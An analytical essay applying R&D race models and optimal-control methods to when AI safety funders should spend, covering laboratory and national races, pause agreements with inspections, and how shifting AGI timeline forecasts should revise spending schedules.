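In the last two rows of the table, a higher hazard makes the firm's effort grow faster and the funder's effort grow more slowly. Suppose the difficulty is known and the hazard h is constant. The firm stops paying if the rival launches first, so it may never have to pay next year's costs. This has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate, so the firm's effort grows at (r + h)/(1 − η). For a safety funder with linear success and no discounting, effort grows at (r − h)/(1 − η). The illustrative figures below assume a five-year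 median, an 8 percent interest rate and η = 0.3.

| Which progress counts when the deadline comes | Unspent money | Growth of effort per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only a finished project (the firm) | Kept | +31% |
| Only a finished project | Lost | +11% |
| Every unit (the funder in the basic model) | Lost | −8% |

In the middle row, the planner tries to finish as early as its budget allows, so the hazard has no effect on the growth rate. Safety funders should therefore plan for rising effort on work that is useless until it is complete, such as a proof that a certain kind of AI system is safe. This rule doesn't apply to a collection of separate tests and training methods that each help on their own.

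A firm also knows when its product works and can then stop spending. A safety funder may not find out whether it has done enough until AI arrives, so it has to keep spending in cases where a firm would stop.

### Races in which past effort doesn't count

In the 1980 race model by Lee and Wilde, a firm's chance of success this month depends only on what it spends this month. The race is *memoryless*, meaning that each firm faces the same situation every month until someone wins, so it spends at a constant rate. Loury's earlier model (1979) is simpler still, with each firm making a single investment. Reinganum's 1981 model lets firms commit to spending paths that change over time, but Grossman and Shapiro argue that the changes come entirely from an assumed final date by which every project has to end.

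Some safety work, such as watching AI systems for signs of sabotage, is memoryless. It protects people only while somebody is doing it, so spending on it should follow the current danger. Research is different because its results last.

When knowledge accumulates, how effort changes over time depends on how old knowledge combines with new work. In Grossman and Shapiro's version, accumulated progress multiplies the effect of current spending, so effort rises as long as each stage makes a breakthrough more likely. If old knowledge instead gives the firm some chance of success each month even when it spends nothing, the firm gains less from spending as it learns more, and effort falls over time. A safety planner should therefore ask whether past research makes new research more productive or replaces some of it.

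Accumulation also affects how firms respond to each other. In a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, only one firm ends up doing any research, and it almost always behaves as if it had no rival. In Ulrich Doraszelski's 2003 model of a race with knowledge accumulation, the firm that is behind works harder to catch up under some conditions. If AI laboratories behave like Doraszelski's firms, a leader can't assume that its lead will discourage the others and give it time for safety work.

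### When everyone shares the catastrophe

The loser of a patent race misses a prize, but an AI catastrophe would harm the winner as well as the losers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about each other's abilities can also increase it, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to give up safety.

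Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revised version of a December 2025 preprint, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on their decisions. Suppose winning is worth 1, ruin is worth −20 to both players, and any deployment has an even chance of causing ruin. Deploying first is worth 0.5 − 10, or −9.5, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −10. The 0.5 advantage from deploying would be the same if ruin were worth −200. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as ruin gets worse, because the expected loss grows while the incentive to go first stays the same. Making players privately liable for the damage or sharing the winner's gains can remove the region.

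This result depends on the rival deploying no matter what the player does. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, waiting is worth −9 instead of −10, which is better than deploying. In this example, players should wait once ruin is more than ten times as bad as the prize is good. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race at all and cooperation becomes stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. So the models differ mainly in whether a player's restraint can influence its rival.

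### Why laboratories race, and how they respond to safety work

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them eliminates the future profits of all three. Arriving one year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

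Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint profits, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires three times as much, 0.75 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. It requires another 7.5 points because delay lowers its odds of winning, for a total of about 8.3. The racing laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent chance under the common rule.

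Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing laboratories finish in 18 months, so that figure isn't evidence that they will. The common rule is also extreme, since it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute in a model where laboratories earn nothing from customers before they finish. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 47 percent.

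One laboratory acting alone can achieve much less. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

Rivals in Gan's model also respond to safety work, unlike the rival in Kamien and Schwartz's model, whose launch date is fixed in advance. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and nobody changes speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But because speed is now less dangerous, the laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. A funder using the basic model would miss this effect because its forecast is fixed.

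Requiring more safety work has the same problem. If every laboratory must use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5, racing laboratories put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers audits but not speed. Gan therefore expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

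### When rivals slow down together

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't later reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is above a steadily rising safety threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

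In one of their examples, an extra unit of capability raises a firm's profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, in the same units of time:

| Hazard of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing, or moving together at the pace of safety |
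| Above 1 | Moving together, but not a permanent race |

Both limits come from the profit growth a firm gives up when it slows to half speed. If both firms slow down, each one's profit grows at 0.5 instead of 1, a loss of 0.5. A firm that slows down alone loses 1, because it keeps falling behind its rival. Between the limits, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone, because its rival may keep racing.

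In this model, two kinds of safety work have different effects, though they have the same effect in the basic model. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9, so firms could either race or move together safely. Raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the limits to 0.25 and 0.5, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. Cutting the hazard above the threshold to 0.4 instead, for example through better emergency shutdowns, leaves racing as the only stable outcome, so firms that had been moving together safely would start to race. A funder who expects firms to cooperate should therefore favour work that lets them advance safely over work that makes racing less dangerous.

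Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If rivals see a new model only when a firm deploys it, that firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before they respond. At intermediate hazards, the firms can keep moving together only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and only further development is dangerous. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the hazard equals the growth in profit a firm would get from further progress while its rival stood still. If firms find out slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. When firms aren't sure that their rival is rational, faster detection can backfire, because each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. This can prevent an early stop until detection becomes faster still. Information can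 also be dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, but there teams choose only once and can't respond to what they see.

### Agreements that run out of time

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same reasoning to two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader pauses alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, which help it less as the gap closes. If both countries pause, this time limit no longer applies, but either might secretly break the agreement.

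Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes: 2.5 for a country if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country discovers the breach in time, it restarts development and both get 1.0. The calculation has three steps:

1. Cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds, while discovery costs 1.5. A country is therefore willing to comply if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32 percent.
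2. A country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, this buys inspections that find a breach at a rate of 5.6 percent a month.
3. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of discovery. The agreement works only if a secret programme would take at least that long to catch up.

Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The agreement therefore stops working after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. At the original cost, the agreement also can't start if the follower has as much compute as the leader,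 because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

These dates depend on how much harm the countries expect from a race. With the risks in Gan's takeoff scenario, a race that starts at once has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. In this scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

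A rule that binds only the leader can increase the worldwide risk of catastrophe. In the same scenario, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up by using less safe systems. These figures assume that the danger ends when either country completes the takeoff.

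If both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research and inspectors can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable, and their agreement to pause lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Safety work early in the pause therefore helps prolong it. But the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, which is more than twice as long. Unless monitoring became much cheaper, a planner counting on that pause should have the most important safety work ready well before 2040.

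## Revising the schedule as timeline beliefs change

A planner's forecast can change partway through a schedule because a pause fails, a rival gets ahead or someone publishes a new measurement of AI progress. Most of the schedules so far are *open-loop*, meaning the planner decides today what to spend on each future date and then follows that plan. A *feedback policy* instead sets spending on each date based on the money, research and beliefs the planner has at that time.

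An open-loop schedule and a feedback policy can differ even if beliefs never change. The open-loop schedule for the funder with a five-year median and $4 billion starts at $769 million a year and falls by 11 percent a year. The matching feedback policy is to spend 19 percent of the remaining money each year. They agree as long as the fund earns the expected 8 percent. If the fund drops to $2.3 billion just after the start, as Cook and Corlouer's estimate would have after the collapse of FTX, the open-loop schedule runs out of money in four and a half years. Under the feedback policy, spending falls to $442 million a year and the money never runs out.

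### When the only news is that AI has not arrived

A planner who reaches 2030 without AI has learned something about how hard AI is to build. But the plan for 2030 doesn't need to change, because it was made for the case where AI had not arrived by then.

In the earlier example with two possible arrival dates, the best schedule spends 2.29 of the four units of money in the first year and 0.57 in each of the others. If AI hasn't arrived after year one, the planner has 1.71 units left and knows that AI will arrive in year four. Splitting the money evenly gives 0.57 a year, the same as in the original schedule.

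Reaching date t without an arrival divides the probability of arrival at every later date by the same number, G(t), the probability of no arrival by t. This raises the value of every remaining schedule by the same factor, so the best schedule does not change.

Learning of this kind can still produce an unusual schedule. Suppose the hazard of AI arriving is constant, and the planner thinks it is equally likely to be 30 percent or 3 percent a year. The chance of five years without an arrival is 22 percent under the high hazard and 86 percent under the low one, so each year without an arrival makes the low hazard more likely. The table assumes linear success, an 8 percent interest rate, no discounting and η = 0.3. Its figures, like the others worked out below, are illustrative.

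| Years without arrival | Probability that the hazard is 30% | Average hazard | Median remaining wait | Growth of effort per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% | 6 years | −12.1% |
| 5 | 21% | 8.6% | 16 years | −0.8% |
| 10 | 6% | 4.7% | 21 years | +4.7% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 23 years | +7.0% |

Effort falls by 26 percent over the first five and a half years, then rises as the average hazard drops below the interest rate. It passes its starting level after about 13 years. The planner can work out this whole path on the first day.

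The median wait also grows over time, from 6 years to 16. The planner expected this from the start, though to an outsider it could look like a forecaster postponing a failed prediction again and again. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader something similar about the group's own forecasts. Another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but if arrival starts to look later, the uncertainty may grow because it spreads over more years.

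A planner who treats the average hazard of 16.5 percent as permanent would spend 20 percent of the money in the first year, while the best schedule starts at 2.2 percent. The gap is wide because, under a linear success function, a 3 percent hazard is close to the point where waiting forever becomes best, so the best schedule saves a great deal for the case in which AI is slow to arrive. A success function that levels off would narrow the gap.

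### Belief as a state variable

Measurements of AI capabilities are different, because the planner can't know in advance what they will show. A plan made today for 2030 has to cover both the case where progress has sped up and the case where it has stalled. A single effort level can't suit both, so the planner needs a feedback policy, which sets effort according to what the measurements have shown so far.

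The usual method is to treat belief as another state variable. Let p be the probability that the hazard is 30 percent, and let h(p) be the average hazard, which is 0.3p + 0.03(1 − p). Let V be the best achievable chance of success for a planner with money M, progress R and belief p, if AI hasn't arrived yet. Suppose that reports on AI progress come out at a rate of j per year. The *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation* then reads

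(d + h(p)) V = max over x of [ h(p) Q(R) + v_M (rM − x) + v_R x^η ] − 0.27 p(1 − p) v_p + j (E[V after a report] − V)

The left side is the rate at which the planner's prospects shrink because another catastrophe may strike or AI may arrive and end the planning. The right side lists what replaces them:

- The bracket is close to the Hamiltonian of the basic model, with h(p) in place of f(t) e^(−dt).
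- The next term is the drift in belief while nothing happens. At p = 50 percent, p falls by almost 7 points a year. The planner multiplies this drift by v_p, the effect of belief on V.
- The last term is the average change in V when a report comes out.

The planner still chooses effort so that the last dollar is worth as much spent on research as saved. But both shadow values now depend on p, so the best level of effort jumps when a report changes the planner's beliefs.

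The last term is never negative, so expecting news never lowers the chance of success for a planner who can respond to it. Under a fixed schedule, the chance of success is an average of the chances under the two hazards, weighted by belief, so its graph against p is a straight line. The planner can choose the best schedule for each p, so its best chance of success follows the top edge of many such lines, which is straight or curves upward. Reports may move p up or down but leave its expected value unchanged, so the expected best chance after a report is at least the best chance at the present p.

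The equation is much harder to solve than the basic model. Pontryagin's method finds one path from today's position, but solving this equation means finding V for every combination of the state variables. With 100 values for each variable, a model with money, progress and belief has a million combinations. Splitting progress into separate stocks of research and influence raises that to 100 million.

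### What a signal is worth

In a two-period example that can be solved by hand, a planner has one unit of money, and each period produces work equal to the square root of the money spent in it. There is a 50 percent chance that AI arrives after the first period, in which case only the first period's work counts.

Without a signal, the planner spends 0.8 in the first period and 0.2 in the second, and expects 1.118 units of progress. If a perfect signal arrives before any spending, half the time it shows that AI will come early, and the planner spends everything at once and makes 1 unit of progress. The other half it shows that AI will come late, and the planner splits spending evenly and makes 1.414 units. The average is 1.207, about 8 percent more than without the signal.

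A less reliable signal is worth much less.

| How often the signal is right | Expected progress | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 1.118 | None |
| 60% | 1.122 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.150 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 1.207 | 8.0% |

A signal that is right 60 percent of the time moves the planner's belief by only 10 percentage points. Moving a little money from one period to the other hardly changes the result when the schedule is close to the best one, so acting on a slightly wrong belief does almost no harm.

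In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) asked the same question of the two models he had built with Corlouer. He computed the best schedule for short timelines (median 2027) and for medium timelines (median 2039). He then measured how much someone who changes their mind gains by switching to the best schedule for their new belief. The gains are in the discounted chance of success, judged by the new belief, at the medium level of difficulty.

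| Change of belief | Main model (spending money) | Second model (using up capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| From certainty in medium timelines to certainty in short ones | +20% | +18% |
| From certainty in short timelines to certainty in medium ones | +35% | +45% |

Cook's summary gives a 40 percent gain for the first change and 20 percent for the second, the reverse of the pattern in the table. The summary has probably swapped the two directions, since the rest of the post matches the table. Cook writes there that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, especially if the problem is hard. Someone who wrongly expects AI soon spends money that could have grown for years, and can't get it back.

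Most planners are less certain than this, and so have less to gain. In the main model, the schedule for medium timelines scores 0.178 if timelines are short and 0.172 if they are medium, while the best schedule for each case scores 0.213 and 0.172. A planner with equal credence in both can therefore expect at least 0.175 without further information and 0.1925 with perfect information. Perfect information thus raises the expected score by at most 10 percent, close to the figure in the two-period example. The same calculation for the second model gives at most 6 percent.

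Cook found little or no gain from revising the schedule when credence in short timelines moves by less than 10 points, and very little when it moves between 40 and 60 percent. In the main model, a small change in credence can nonetheless shift the best schedule a long way towards early spending. The gain can still be small because the early and late schedules are equally good at the credence where the best schedule switches from late to early.

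Cook also considered how long someone should be willing to spend thinking about timelines. He warned readers to take his rough model of the work lost to this thinking with "a massive grain of salt". Given the gains in the table, someone who learns that AI is 17 years away rather than five benefits overall if the thinking took less than 4.4 years. For someone who learns the reverse, the limit is 10 months, because fewer years remain in which to benefit. Both limits assume that the thinking changes the person's mind completely. Nobody can expect that in advance, since a person who expects to be persuaded should already have changed their estimate.

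These results depend on Cook's guesses for the model's inputs, and he expected the gains to be lower once a funder allows for uncertainty about those inputs. The results also include only the gains from changing the schedule after news comes, not those from preparing for it beforehand.

### Keeping options open

A planner who expects news should usually spend a little less before it arrives. In the two-period example, the planner would spend 0.40 in the first half of the first period if no signal were coming. If the planner knows a signal will arrive halfway through that period, the best amount is 0.35. The money held back has *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open.

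The planner loses little by getting the signal halfway through the first period. Expected progress is 1.197, a gain of 7.1 percent instead of 8.0, because the planner can still spend the remaining money in the second half of the period if AI is about to arrive. But this requires changing the spending the same day. If hiring and vetting take half a period, new spending begins only when the first period is over. The signal is then useless because the planner already knows whether AI has arrived.

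Irreversible commitments reduce the option value more gradually. If the planner has already promised half of the 0.8 and half of the 0.2 to grantees, a perfect signal before the first period is worth 5.7 percent instead of 8.0. Multi-year grants reduce option value in this way, though they also let researchers take on longer projects. Work that hastens AI is worse in this respect, because the planner can't withdraw a published method after learning that time is short.

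Slow hiring makes it harder to increase spending than to cut it. A funder that learns AI is further away than expected can cut next year's budget fairly easily, but one that learns AI is close may have billions of dollars and nobody to give them to. To keep the option of speeding up, the funder has to pay in advance for grantmakers, vetted proposals and trained researchers, even if it doesn't plan to use them fully. Expecting news about timelines can therefore be a reason to spend more on building capacity and less on work that uses it up. Cook noted that many activities both build capacity and use it, since people who work at full stretch also gain skills they will need later, and this makes a mistaken early push less wasteful.

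Information has no value if every plausible belief leads to the same action. Cook thought the community in 2022 was spending far less than even medium timelines justified, so a small increase was right whatever one's forecast. A funder in that position shouldn't delay its next grant for a better forecast.

### How far forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project keeps the longest public record of such revisions. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, where AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 medians below are approximate because they are inferred from the group's statement that its medians had moved about a year and a half closer. The spending shares come from the constant-hazard formula,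 with the same 8 percent interest rate, 2 percent discount rate and η of 0.3 as before.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Share of money to spend per year | Lifland's median | Share of money to spend per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (Kokotajlo), April 2025 (Lifland) | 2027 | 39% | 2031 | 15% |
| August 2025 (Kokotajlo), July 2025 (Lifland) | End of 2029 | 22% | 2033 | 12% |
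| January 2026 | December 2030 | 19% | January 2035 | 10% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 30% | Mid-2033 | 13% |

The passage of time explains part of this. Under a constant hazard, each year without AI moves the median a year later. Kokotajlo's median moved almost three and a half years later during 2025, so about two and a half years of that shift came from new information. Over the next three months it moved a year and a half earlier, although the passage of time alone would have moved it slightly later.

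The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of such AI before 2028, which implies spending at a rate of at least 54 percent a year. A funder who followed Kokotajlo's forecasts would have halved its spending rate in 2025 and then, even at the low end of the November range, raised it to more than two and a half times the reduced rate in ten months. The earlier forecasts are not strictly comparable with this one, because in August the AI Futures Project began assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

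These changes are much larger than those that hardly matter in Cook's model, but some others are not. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November, according to Inc. Russia. A planner who made the same revision would probably have little reason to change their schedule.

Some revisions were based on measurements and others on judgement. In April, after METR published new data, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can handle from 5.5 months to about 4. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

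The group also quickly revised its view of how events compared with its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By August their estimate was 70 to 90 percent. In November they calculated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Three different methods had given nearly the same date for an Automated Coder in August, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but that agreement was a poor guide to how far the forecast might still move.

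The measurement behind the November revision was noisy. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who revise their forecasts because of the report are therefore relying largely on METR's judgement.

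Lifland and colleagues responded to the news by keeping only the futures simulated by their model in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027, earlier than in any of their simpler extrapolations, which ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This filtering is practical, but it treats the measurement as exact. A planner can instead keep every simulated future and weight each one by how likely METR would have been to report such a figure in it.

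A planner might start by giving such a speed-up a 4 percent probability, roughly what Kokotajlo's August model gave it. A report that is ten times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one would raise that probability to 29 percent, and a report that is 50 times as likely would raise it to 68 percent. The result also depends on how much the planner trusted the model's estimate, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that the model was wrong.

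Measurements may not improve, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. The results also depend on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's suite if the results were easy and cheap to check. Its author had expected a factor of four. When tasks were picked at random inside AI companies, AI could handle ones a half to a third as long as METR's. The author's forecast shifted towards faster progress, while Naam, who relied on tasks from inside OpenAI and Google, shifted towards slower progress.

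Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people revised their timelines too late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months before METR confirmed it. He also worried that some were now overreacting. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A funder can avoid both problems by spending quickly on work that is ready now and keeping enough money and staff for a second effort. It can also decide beforehand which measurements would make it change its spending rate, and by how much, so that it doesn't have to redesign the whole schedule in a week because of a noisy report.
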